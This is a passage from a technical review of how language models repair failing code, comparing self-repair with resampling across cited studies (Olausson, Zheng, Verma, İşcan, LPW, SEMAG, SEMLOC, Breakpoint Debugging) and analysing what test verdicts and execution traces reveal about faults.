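| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

The failed programs, the tests, the error messages and the model that wrote the repairs were the same in both columns. Only the explanation changed, so the extra 19 points must come from it. GPT-4's own explanations of the failures were limiting its repairs.

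The explanations support this reading. On a quick check, Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The participants expressed doubt in 7 of their explanations, while GPT-4 expressed none. Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the participants were not simply giving away the answer.

However, an explanation can contain more than a diagnosis. Large changes, such as treating the task as a different kind of problem, appeared in 23 of the participants' explanations and 18 of GPT-4's. Such advice helps the model solve the task even if it doesn't identify the fault in the failed program. The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4's explanations were the weak step in 2023, but it can't show how much of the human advantage came from finding faults and how much from knowing a better algorithm.

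It also sets a limit on the sceptical view. If explanations made no difference, nobody could have improved the repairs by writing better ones.

### Repair on competition problems

In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. Each method could generate three programs per problem. The researchers used the visible tests to choose which program to submit and hidden tests to check it. In some versions, they also gave the model a *reasoning prompt*, an instruction to think about the problem first, for example by explaining the sample inputs and outputs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

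| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Three fresh programs, reasoning prompts | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| One program, up to two repairs | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| One program, up to two repairs, reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Plain repair raised the two Llama models' scores by 2 to 3 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 4.5. Repair with reasoning prompts beat resampling for all three models, which is the best equal-budget result for repair in this section. It is less impressive as evidence of diagnosis, because the reasoning prompts were mostly about the problem rather than the failed program, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that understanding the problem mattered more on these tasks than repairing code from detailed feedback.

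The other difficulty is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. These results used a low temperature, 0.2, at which fresh programs tend to resemble one another, so resampling helps much less. At a temperature of 1.0, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reasoning prompts solved 27.7% of problems using repair and 26.4% using fresh programs. Repair's lead was 1.3 points, half the 2.6 points at the lower temperature.

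More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. Zheng and colleagues tried four kinds: a verdict alone, the failed tests, the failed and passed tests together, and values recorded during the run. With more detailed feedback, each new program was more similar to the last, and most models did best with the simpler kinds. Small edits can fix a minor mistake in an otherwise sound program, but not a program that uses the wrong method.

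### Decay over repeated repairs

If models keep making small edits to a bad program, later repairs should achieve less and less. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured this for 18 models on HumanEval, with one initial attempt and up to five repairs. They described the effectiveness of attempt $t$ by the curve

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $E_0$ is the initial effectiveness and $\lambda$ the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2 / \lambda$ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with $\lambda = 0.46$, that is 1.5 attempts, and for Llama 3.1 8B, with $\lambda = 1.11$, it is 0.6. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

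The decline alone does not show that the models diagnosed badly, because the easiest problems are solved first and so resampling has diminishing returns too. Adnan and Kuhn then ran a more useful experiment. They kept the total at six attempts but cleared the model's conversation history partway through, so that it started again from the task. They used each model's decay curve to choose when to restart. When they restarted at the point where the curve had fallen by 80%, all nine models in the experiment solved more problems, by 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 72.6% to 81.7%.

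Restarting helped the strongest models solve at most a few more problems, and Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using the same benchmark they used to measure the gains. Still, the weaker models clearly did better when they started over without seeing their failed programs.

### The failed program as an anchor

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, offers an explanation. A model that sees its failed program tends to reproduce it with small changes, an effect Verma calls *anchoring*. The experiment used MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a failure, each model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

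- the task alone, which is resampling;
- the failed program and a notice that it was wrong;
- the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the returned value;
- the same information, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt and 74.9% with resampling. It solved 68.8% in each of the three repair conditions, so neither the test values nor a written diagnosis improved on the bare notice. Comparing repair only with the first attempt would suggest that test feedback added 12.2 points, but repair scored 6.1 points lower than resampling with the same budget.

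Between 33% and 68% of the retries that followed a failed program were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Asking for a diagnosis before the retry reduced this copying by about a third, but this approach used 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling with the smallest model and 2.5 times as many with the largest.

The disadvantage shrank as the models improved. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% with resampling and 74.3% with a written diagnosis, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.0% and 82.8%, which is effectively a tie. Verma found the same pattern in DeepSeek-Coder models. Showing the failed program lowered the solve rate by 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks at first, and by 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Staying close to the first program does less harm when that program is good, because more of it is worth keeping.

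### İşcan's placebo experiment

When a model receives its failed program together with test results, the prompt gains code, a notice that the code failed, facts about the failure, and extra length. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tried to measure these separately by using a placebo, which was text with the same form as the real feedback but without its information.

The three models were very small, with 0.5, 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks came from the extended benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+. İşcan kept only the pairs of a model and a task in which the model had written eight programs and none had passed the visible tests. The main sample had 290 such pairs. For each pair, the model wrote four new programs under each of five conditions, and the pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

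| Added to the task description | Units solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| The failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The failed program and a placebo | 11 |

The placebo listed general statements about requirements, one for each failed test in the real version. Every prompt that contained a failed program also included a statement that the model's solution had failed and a request for a different one.

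In İşcan's unit-by-unit comparison, resampling solved 25 units that prompting with the failed program alone did not, and missed 7 that it did, a net gain of 18. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least this lopsided in favour of resampling would occur about once in a thousand experiments. Adding the failed tests to the program also gained a net 18 units, and this combination beat the placebo by 15. So including the failed program reduced the model's performance, and real information about the failure made up for the loss in a way that the similar-looking placebo text did not.

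But this only raised the models' success rate to that of resampling. Showing the models the program with its failed tests solved 26 units, as did resampling, and only 6 units were solved by both. With success rates of 9%, two runs of the same method could also solve largely different units, so the small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the methods suit different tasks.

In a sixth condition, İşcan told the model that its solution had failed but didn't show it the program. The model solved 23 units, close to the 26 it solved with resampling, so being told of the failure probably did little harm by itself. The harm came from including the failed program, either because of the code itself or possibly because it lengthened the prompt from about 400 characters to 1,300. İşcan's design can't separate these two explanations.

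The result for the failed tests is less secure than its statistics make it look. İşcan had noticed the main effects in an earlier run and confirmed them with new programs on the same 290 units. On a separate sample of 60 units, resampling beat the failed program by only 1, and the placebo did better than the real facts, solving 3 units that they did not and missing 1 that they solved. These numbers are too small to overturn the main result, but they don't support it on new units.

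Later trials were also discouraging. İşcan selected 69 units in which the model's best program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, where repair should be most likely to work. When shown that program with its failed tests, the model solved a net 6 more units than with resampling, a difference that could be due to chance, and only 1 more than with the placebo. When the failed tests were replaced with a record of what the program had returned or raised, the net gains were 3 over resampling and 1 over the placebo.

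Verma and İşcan agree that showing small models a failed program by itself makes them worse. They disagree about test results, which added nothing measurable in Verma's experiment but helped in İşcan's main sample. This may be because İşcan used only tasks that a model had failed eight times, or because most of İşcan's models were smaller than Verma's. Neither found that test results made repair better than starting over.

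### Stronger models and longer programs

Defenders of self-diagnosis can reply that these experiments tested it under conditions where it was bound to do badly. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to use a test result that a large model could use easily. Arimbur gives this reply some support. Four models from 2024 and 2025 had five attempts at each HumanEval problem, either writing one program and repairing it four times or writing five programs from scratch. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

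| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Repair solved fewer problems than resampling with the weakest model, and as many or more with the others. It also used fewer tokens, and less than half as many with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3. But repair's lead with the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 2.4 points, or 4 problems, and that model's score before any repair varied by 3 points between runs. Arimbur also ran repair at a temperature of 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the two methods started from different programs, and part of the difference may not come from feedback.

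The equal-budget results suggest that repair stops being harmful somewhere around 7 to 30 billion parameters for models of this period. It is less clear whether repair then becomes much better than resampling, because HumanEval is too easy to test this. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems at the first attempt and essentially all of them within two, which left too few failures to fit a curve.

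Task length may matter more than model size. Writing a new ten-line function takes about as much computation as repairing the old one, so resampling loses little. But suppose a program has ten parts, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. A new program is correct with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. A typical failed program has two wrong parts, and if the model rewrites only those two, it succeeds with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. It can do this only if it knows which two parts are wrong, so locating the fault becomes more valuable as programs get longer. Short benchmark tasks show little of that advantage.

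A proper test of the reply would need strong current agents and long tasks that they still fail. Such tasks exist, since OpenAI estimated that its agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. After a failure, some agents would start again from the task. Others would continue with the failed program and receive the verdict, the test results, or the test results together with their own written diagnosis. A placebo group would receive a diagnosis of similar length written for a different failure. All groups would need the same temperature and token budget, including reasoning tokens, and success would mean passing hidden tests. People would also have to check whether each diagnosis was correct, to see whether correct ones led to more successful repairs.

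None of the experiments above combines these features. Agents are also harder to study because they usually run their code many times before submitting it, so even a first submission may contain a dozen repairs. To measure what those repairs contribute, experimenters would have to control the feedback the agent gets each time it runs a test, not only after the finished program fails.

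## Finding a fault by comparing two explanations

Olausson and colleagues found that better explanations led to better repairs, but that many of GPT-4's own explanations were wrong. On the third view, even a flawed explanation can help locate a fault. The model explains step by step how a test's expected answer comes about, and the step where this explanation differs from a record of the run narrows down where the fault can be.

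### The first step at which two accounts differ

For the test `sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6`, a test explanation can show the running total a correct program should hold after each element, while the execution trace shows the total the faulty program held.

| After element | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the test explanation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total in the run | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

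The two explanations differ at the first element, where the total should still be 0 but is 1. Only line 5 changes the total inside the loop, and it runs only when the condition in line 4 holds. So the condition accepted an odd number, which suggests that the fault is in line 4.

Later differences are harder to interpret. After the third element the totals are 2 and 4, but the program's total already includes an unwanted 1, so a reader has to separate the new error from the old one. In hardware debugging, *VeriPilot* (2026) also starts its search at the earliest difference, comparing the states of a chip design with those of a reference model. Engineers trust that reference model, whereas the reference here is text that a language model wrote.

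The two explanations of `sum_even` start from the same list and end at different values, 6 and 4, so they must first differ at some step. The test explanation only has to be correct up to that step for the step to lead to the fault, so a mistake at the third element would not have mattered.

The two explanations must also follow the same method. A correct program that went through the list from the end would hold totals of 4, 4, 6 and 6, which would differ from those in the test explanation from the first step.

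### LPW, from plan to repair

Lei and colleagues built this comparison into LPW, a system in which the model writes its program and its test explanation from the same plan, which reduces the mismatch between their methods.

1. The model writes a plan for the task in plain English.
2. For each visible test, the model works through the plan by hand and records the intermediate values. This very detailed test explanation is the *derivation*. If it ends at a value other than the expected one, the model revises the plan.
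3. The model reviews every step of the derivation and writes a new one if it finds a wrong value.
4. The model writes a program from the task, the plan and the derivations.
5. The model adds print statements, and the computer runs the program on the visible tests. If they all pass, the work is done.
6. For the first test that fails, the model compares the printed log with the derivation. It writes an error analysis that covers where the two differ, why, and what to change.
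7. The model explains the program line by line, then rewrites it using this explanation and the error analysis. The new program goes back to step 5.

Lei and colleagues allowed up to twelve rounds for the planning steps and twelve for the repairs. If no derivation passes steps 2 and 3, LPW stops without writing a program.

The prompt for step 6 contains a worked example in which a program should decide whether an integer reads the same backwards. The test's expected output for -121 is `False`. In the derivation, the number becomes the text "-121", which differs from its reverse, "121-". In the log, the number becomes "121", which equals its reverse. The model has to find the first value recorded for the result in each account, `False` in the derivation and `True` in the log, and go back through the steps that produced it. Those steps show that the program dropped the minus sign.

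In one real case, GPT-3.5 had to return the *k* largest numbers in a list, but the task description left their order unclear. Working through a visible test in step 2 revealed that the model's first plan was wrong. The program then sorted the numbers in descending order but never reversed them, and the comparison in step 6 revealed the missing reversal. None of the other methods in the experiment solved this task.

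### How much of the gain comes from the comparison

LPW did better than the earlier repair systems. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, judged by hidden tests.

| Model and tasks | First program | Self-Debugging | LDB | LPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 74.4 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.4 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 45.7 | not tested | 54.3 | 59.3 |
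| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 28.0 | not tested | 29.3 | 34.7 |

The LiveCodeBench sample had 140 problems, so LPW's lead over LDB there is 7 problems.

These scores don't come from the comparison alone, because the plan and the derivation also help the model write a better first program. Lei and colleagues tested LPW on GPT-3.5 with parts removed to see what each part contributed.

| Version of LPW | HumanEval | MBPP |
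|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| No repair | 79.9 | 72.2 |
| No derivations | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| No plan and no derivations | 86.0 | 73.0 |

On HumanEval, the plan and derivations raised the model's score from 74.4% to 79.9% before any repair. Repair added another 9.1 points, but most of that gain probably didn't need a derivation. Without the plan or derivations, the model reached 86.0% by repairing its ordinary first programs using the printed log and its own line-by-line explanation. LDB started from the same programs and scored 3.1 points lower.

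The derivations therefore added 3.0 points on HumanEval (5 problems) and 2.8 points on MBPP, counting their effects on both the first draft and the repairs. No version of LPW used the derivations for drafting but not for repair, so we don't know how much each step contributed. The comparison probably accounts for at most 3 points, which is small compared with the overall gain of 14.6 points.

Results with Llama 3 also suggest that planning matters more. On MBPP, LPW solved 73.6% of the tasks and LDB 57.2%, the largest gap between them in the study. But MapCoder, which writes several plans and tries them in turn without checking them first, solved 71.4%.

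When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o as many tokens for resampling as LPW used, LPW did better on both APPS and CodeContests. On APPS, resampling stopped improving after roughly 6,000 tokens, and LPW overtook it at roughly 40,000. This is good evidence for the whole method on hard problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because LPW also used tokens for plans and derivations. On HumanEval and MBPP, LDB solved more problems per token than LPW.

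The failures help explain why the comparison contributes so little. Lei and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's derivations for HumanEval by hand. The model had produced an accepted derivation for 155 of the 164 problems, and 152 of those were correct. All 146 correct programs came from correct derivations. When a plan left out a condition, such as what to do with negative numbers, the derivation and the program left it out too. In such cases the two explanations share the mistake, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

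LPW failed to solve 18 problems. It produced no program for 9 of them, and for 6, both the plan and the derivation omitted a condition. Only one program differed from a correct derivation. The derivation split a text into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but the program split it only at full stops. Comparing the two on a text with a question mark would have exposed the fault.

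When LPW solved a problem by repair, the model seems to have used the comparison, since only one corrected program departed from the error analysis. Lei and colleagues report this check only for successful repairs, so the check doesn't show how often the analysis was wrong.

### Four levels of effort in SEMAG

*SEMAG* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses LPW's comparison only for problems that methods needing less computation don't solve. At the first level, the model writes a program. If that fails the visible tests, the model writes a plan and a derivation and tries again. The third level is LPW's repair loop, in which the model adds print statements and compares the log with the derivation. At the fourth level, several agents propose other algorithms and another agent chooses one.

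SEMAG moves from the third level to the fourth when two successive logs are nearly identical, which suggests that the repairs are changing little. It compares the logs by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to the length of the longer log. SEMAG can also search the web for a better model and switch to it.

With GPT-4o throughout, SEMAG solved 65.0% of LiveCodeBench problems and 38.0% of CodeContests problems, while LPW solved 59.3% and 34.7%. Comparing the two explanations seems to have contributed only a little to this result. Peng and colleagues count the problems by level.

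| Tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 148 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| CodeContests | 37 | 6 | 5 | 102 |

If the counts record the highest level each problem reached, the comparison settled 4 of the 59 LiveCodeBench problems that reached it, and 5 of 107 on CodeContests, before the debate began. These figures may understate the comparison's value, because a program that still fails after the debate goes back to the third level for more repairs.

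Removing parts of the system gives mixed evidence on whether the comparison helps. A comparison needs a derivation and an agent that uses it to suggest repairs. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the system scored 80.5% with suggestions but no derivation and 82.9% with both, a gain of 4 problems. With the debate switched on, adding the derivation raised the score from 83.5% to 91.5%, a gain of 13 problems. Peng and colleagues infer that the parts reinforce one another, but they don't show how a debate would make derivations so much more useful. The derivation also guides the writing of the program, so even the larger gain can't be attributed entirely to the comparison.

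### Comparisons in words and comparisons by machine

An earlier method is a cleaner test of this approach. Like Chen and colleagues' procedure for database queries, it compares two explanations in words. In *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation*, Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) had the model explain how the task's example tests work and write a program from that explanation. If the program failed, the model summarised what the code did, without looking for mistakes. It then compared the summary with its original explanation, reworded the explanation to emphasise whatever the code had missed, and wrote a new program.

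Tian and colleagues then replaced only this second stage with ordinary self-repair. GPT-3.5 solved 90.2% of HumanEval with the comparison and 86.0% with self-repair. On 300 APPS problems, it solved 35.7% and 30.7% respectively. Both versions began with the same method for understanding the task, so the difference of 4 to 5 points comes from the second stage. Locating the fault better may not explain all of the difference, because a model that writes a program from a reworded task description is partly starting over, which often helps weaker models.

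In *CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025), the model steps through both its plan and its failed program without running any code, so the second explanation is a trace written by the model. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, the system solved 92.1% of problems with neither simulation, 93.3% with either one alone, and 95.1% with both, a total gain of 5 problems. Passing the results to LDB, which uses values recorded at runtime, raised the score to 97.6%, so the simulations had left some repairable faults unfixed.

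Other recent systems use a similar contrast to search larger programs. *SieveFL* (2026) has a model describe what a failing test expects and what happened instead, then uses the description as a query to find the faulty code. In *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), agents check proposed repairs against values recorded during the failing run. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses disagreement to detect bad explanations.

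In all these methods, a language model makes the comparison, and it may misread a log or overlook a difference. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the computer make the comparison instead. The model writes Python expressions that should be true at particular points in the program, and the computer checks them during the tests. For `sum_even`, a check after line 5 could require `n` to be even. It would fail as soon as the program added 1.

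The paper's example is a softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The function should first subtract the largest number from every element to keep the values from growing too large to compute, but the faulty version adds it. The model writes two checks, one that no element is positive after this line and one that every final result lies between 0 and 1. The second check fails only in the two failing tests, but it detects a symptom rather than the fault. The first check fails in all four tests, including two that pass because the fault doesn't affect the final result when the numbers are small. To decide between such candidates, the system has the model rewrite the line each one points to and reruns the tests. All four tests pass only when the model changes the addition back to subtraction.

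Yang and colleagues tested this method with four models on 809 real faults from GitHub projects. The method ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of cases, compared with 82.0% when a model received the same information in one prompt and 50.0% when it saw only the function. The test information therefore helped a great deal, but the formal comparison did not improve accuracy.

The comparison did help show which answers to trust. The system had a repair that passed all the tests for 68.4% of its first choices, and 93.6% of those choices were right. When the researchers asked the models directly, the models reported at least 90% confidence in 76.2% of their answers, and 84.1% of those answers were right. The faults came from other people's code, so the result concerns fault localisation in general. It still suggests that, at least when a model already has the tests, a comparison may be more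 useful for checking a diagnosis than for finding one.

### What each disagreement means

When a test fails, we can compare the expected value, the test explanation, the trace and the model's output explanation. What a mismatch means depends on which two of these differ.

| What differs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Test explanation and expected value | The model misread the task or made a slip, the task description is incomplete, or the test is wrong |
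| Test explanation and trace | The code has a fault near the first difference, the derivation is wrong, or the program uses another valid method |
| Output explanation and trace | The model misdescribes its own program |
| Test explanation and output explanation | The code departs from what the model intended, or one of the accounts is wrong |
| Nothing | The program is right on this input, but may be wrong on others |

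The comparison with the expected value has to come first. If the model took "even numbers" to mean the numbers at even positions, counting from 0 as Python does, it would add 1 and 3. Its derivation would then match the faulty run at every step, with totals of 1, 1, 4 and 4, and only the test's expected value, 6, would show that both are wrong.

A mismatch with the expected value can come from a flaw in the task description or the test rather than a mistake by the model. One HumanEval task is to sort a list of numbers by the sum of their digits, but the description omits the rule for how a minus sign affects the sum. GPT-4o's derivations repeatedly failed to match the expected answer, and LPW stopped without a solution. When Lei and colleagues added the missing rule to the description, the model solved the task. The model could not have distinguished the missing rule from a wrong expected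 value by the mismatch alone.

If the derivation reaches the expected value and the run doesn't, the fault is probably in the code, because the trace accurately records the run and the derivation has passed one check. LPW's sixth step handles this case.

The two explanations can also differ partway through a test that passes. For the list `[1, 3, 4]`, the running totals in `sum_even` should be 0, 0 and 4, but the faulty program produces 1, 4 and 4. The final totals match, so the test passes, but the fault is visible in the first total. Yang and colleagues' checks can catch this kind of difference, as the softmax example shows, but LPW can't because it compares explanations only after a test fails. However, a difference on a passing test is weaker evidence of a fault, since a correct program that works in another way would also produce one.

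A mismatch between the output explanation and the trace suggests that the model misread its code. This is a reason to distrust any diagnosis based on that explanation, but it doesn't locate the fault.

Such mistakes are harder to catch without a real run. In *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons through the program's execution and accepts the program if the predicted result equals the expected value. A mismatch could mean that the program is wrong or that the model predicted its result incorrectly. *QualityFlow* also checks doubtful tests by having the model work out the answer without seeing the program, so that a faulty program can't influence the result.

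Full agreement can miss faults that the visible tests don't expose. With GPT-4o, 12.9% of LPW's programs for LiveCodeBench and 19.3% of those for CodeContests passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. In one HumanEval task, the program had to count sentences that begin with the word "I", but GPT-4o's program checked for the letter. No visible test included a sentence that began with another word starting with "I". After Lei and colleagues made one of the failed hidden tests visible, the model wrote a correct program.

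### Derivations written with the answer in view

The derivation is the weakest part of LPW's procedure because the model knows the expected answer while writing it. In the test for `sum_even`, the expected answer, 6, is also the sum of 1, 2 and 3. A model that mistakenly thinks it should add every number except the last could write totals of 1, 3, 6 and 6 and reach the right answer. This derivation differs at the first element from the trace of a correct program, which is 0, 2, 2 and 6, so comparing the two would wrongly place the fault in a correct condition. No current model would misread such a simple task this way, but the same thing can happen in harder tasks, where many different calculations give the expected value.

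A model can also claim that its result matches when it doesn't. Lei and colleagues evidently expected this, because the prompt for their review step includes a warning example that shows the model how to notice it. In the example, a derivation starts from the digits `[-1, 2]`, loses the minus sign and arrives at `[1, 3]`, but then gives its result as `[-1, 1]`, the value the test expects.

SEMAG's published prompts include no such review, and one of its printed examples shows what can happen without one. GPT-3.5 had to write a function that decodes text in which each letter has been shifted five places forward in the alphabet. For its derivation it used the input "fghij", which should decode to "abcde", but gave the expected output as "fghij". It then shifted the letters forward instead of back, made arithmetic errors, arrived at "jklmn", and wrote that this matched.

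The program it wrote was nevertheless correct and moved each letter back by 5. When the tests failed, the model compared the almost empty log with the bad derivation and attributed the failure to the subtraction. Its repair moved each letter forward by 21, which is equivalent in a 26-letter alphabet. The tests probably failed because they call both the encoding and the decoding function, and the program contained only the decoding function. The final version in the example contains both functions and restores the original subtraction. A single case can't show how often this happens, but Peng and colleagues printed it to illustrate how their system works.

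LPW's review offers some protection, but the reviewer is the same model and also sees the expected answer. Tian and colleagues instead had the model explain an example test, then masked the output in that explanation and asked the model to work it out from the remaining reasoning. If it got a different value, it had to correct its understanding before writing any code. In their example, GPT-3.5's first explanation gave the right output only because the task description contained it, and masking the output exposed the faulty reasoning.

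Removing this check and the correction that follows it lowered GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 90.2% to 81.1%. That is about twice the loss from replacing the comparison with self-repair, so getting the test explanation right seems to have mattered more than comparing it with the code. But masking can't catch every wrong derivation. The rule that adds every number except the last still gives 6 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` even when the answer is hidden. A second test with the list `[2, 2]` would expose the error, because the rule gives 2 and the correct answer is 4.

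## What runtime values tell a model that a failed test does not

The failed test of `sum_even` shows that the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]` should give 6 but gives 4. An execution trace also shows that the condition in line 4 was true for 1 and 3. The LDB, InspectCoder and TraceCoder papers all report more repairs when the model gets such values, though the prompts or the number of attempts usually changed too. In November 2026, Adnan and Kuhn examined more directly what the values contribute. They calculated how much different kinds of feedback can reveal about a fault, then compared trace-based repair with resampling.

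### How many bits a failure carries

A crash usually stops the program at *infection*, when the faulty line corrupts a value. An assertion fails only after *propagation*, when the corrupted value has reached the output, and many different faults can produce the same wrong output.

For example, each row below describes a version of `sum_even` with one fault, on a different line in each version. All four return 4 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

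| Faulty line | Value returned | Successive values of `total` |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2: `total = -2` | 4 | -2, 0, 4 |
| Line 3: `for n in numbers[2:]` | 4 | 0, 4 |
| Line 4: `if n % 2 == 1` | 4 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Line 5: `total = n` | 4 | 0, 2, 4 |

Someone who knew these four possibilities could not tell from the returned value alone which fault had occurred, but could tell from the values of `total`.

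Information theory puts numbers on this difference. The *entropy* $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the faulty line $L$, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If 32 lines are equally likely to be faulty, finding the right one takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which an observation $o$ reduces the uncertainty:

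$$I(L; o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o)$$

Here $H(L \mid o)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $o$. In the table, the uncertainty starts at 2 bits. The returned value removes none of it, and the values of `total` remove all of it.

Now write $b$ for the verdict, $y$ for the returned value and $\tau$ for the trace. The trace fixes the returned value, which in turn fixes the verdict, and neither step can add information about the fault, so

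$$I(L; b) \leq I(L; y) \leq I(L; \tau)$$

A test verdict is either pass or fail, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the fault is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, one verdict leaves, on average, at least 4 of the initial 5 bits of uncertainty. A verdict often carries far less than one bit. Suppose a model tries 1,000 equally likely edits one at a time, and only one is correct. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, but the first failed attempt provides only about 0.0014 bits.

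These formulas give an upper limit on what a trace can contribute, but they don't predict what a model will learn from it. Adnan and Kuhn distinguish the information in a trace from its *usable information*, the part that a system with limited computing power can extract. Usable information can fall as a trace gets longer, because irrelevant values may make it harder for the model to pick out the few that matter.

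The argument also leaves out the code, which the model can read. The program and its input determine the run, so a model that could simulate programs perfectly would learn nothing new from a trace. In practice, a trace helps because the model can look up values it might otherwise work out wrongly. On this reasoning, traces should help most with programs that the model simulates badly.

### Breakpoint Debugging after five failed repairs

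Adnan and Kuhn call their method Breakpoint Debugging. When a program fails an assertion on a visible test, the system reruns it, records runtime values and writes them as comments beside the code, a format that *NExT* (2024) had used to train models. The prompt also includes the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. If the program crashes instead, the model receives only the ordinary error message.

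The researchers first ran ordinary repair with the four Qwen2.5 models, allowing an initial program and five repairs per task. They kept the tasks that still ended in an assertion failure and allowed each model six more attempts at each one it had failed. In one condition, all six were fresh samples. In another, the model wrote a new first program and repaired it up to five times using the trace of the first failing test. In the third, it did the same with traces of all the failing visible tests. The table shows the number of tasks solved, pooled across the four models.

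| Benchmark | Failed tasks | Fresh samples | One trace | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The paper's abstract gives the one-trace result on BigCodeBench as 26.7%, but the count, 299 of 1,014, works out to 29.5%. The counts for the four models add up to 299 and match the accuracies printed beside them, so 299 is probably correct.

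On BigCodeBench, every model solved more of its failed tasks when given one trace than when sampled afresh. The difference was 9 tasks for the smallest model and 24 for the largest. Fresh sampling solved a smaller share of the largest model's failed tasks than of the smallest's. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that larger models leave harder tasks unsolved and tend to repeat the same wrong program when sampled again. The two methods effectively tied on HumanEval, and the difference on LiveCodeBench could be due to chance.

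Roughly 96 of the 299 successes did not involve a trace. They came from the new first program, which the model wrote before seeing any feedback and which passed about 9.5% of the time. The repairs that followed solved about 203 more tasks, still clearly ahead of the roughly 132 more solved by five further fresh samples.

Repair with a trace beat resampling on BigCodeBench, but the results don't show how much of the lead came from the recorded values. The experiment didn't include a second run of ordinary repair, with a new first program and error messages but no trace. Such a run would have solved some tasks by luck, and BigCodeBench's error messages already include the input and the expected and actual outputs.

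The models also changed their code more often when they saw a trace. On BigCodeBench, the share of attempted repairs that were identical to the previous program fell from 28% to 8%, and the share that made more tests pass rose from 13% to 17%. The drop in copying probably overstates the effect of the trace, because the 28% appears to come from the original runs, which the researchers selected for having failed. A model that resubmits a faulty program cannot succeed, so new runs would probably have contained less copying even without a trace.

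Showing one trace led to more solved tasks than showing all traces on each benchmark, but the gap was large only on BigCodeBench, where the model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better with all traces. On BigCodeBench, 25% of replies mentioned the trace when the model was given one and 19% when it was given several, which fits the idea that long traces are harder to use. Showing one trace made each call about 15% longer but reduced the number of calls enough to lower total token use by 3.9%. Showing all traces increased total token use by 28%.

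### Slips, misread tasks and wrong algorithms

The system could not produce traces for LiveCodeBench's hidden tests, but this doesn't fully explain the poor result. Even on the visible tests, the models passed 28.5% of the selected tasks with one trace, compared with 27.8% in the original failed runs.

Adnan and Kuhn think the difference depends on what caused the failure. A trace can show where the code departs from a sound plan, as when `sum_even` checks for the wrong remainder. If the model has misread the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, the trace shows the program doing what the model intended. Adnan and Kuhn did not classify the failures by cause, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect and consists of the difference between the benchmarks and earlier findings that models often misunderstand competition problems.

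Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *FLARE*. They inspected 418 programs from LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench that their repair system had failed to fix.

| Cause of the remaining failure | Programs |
|---|---|
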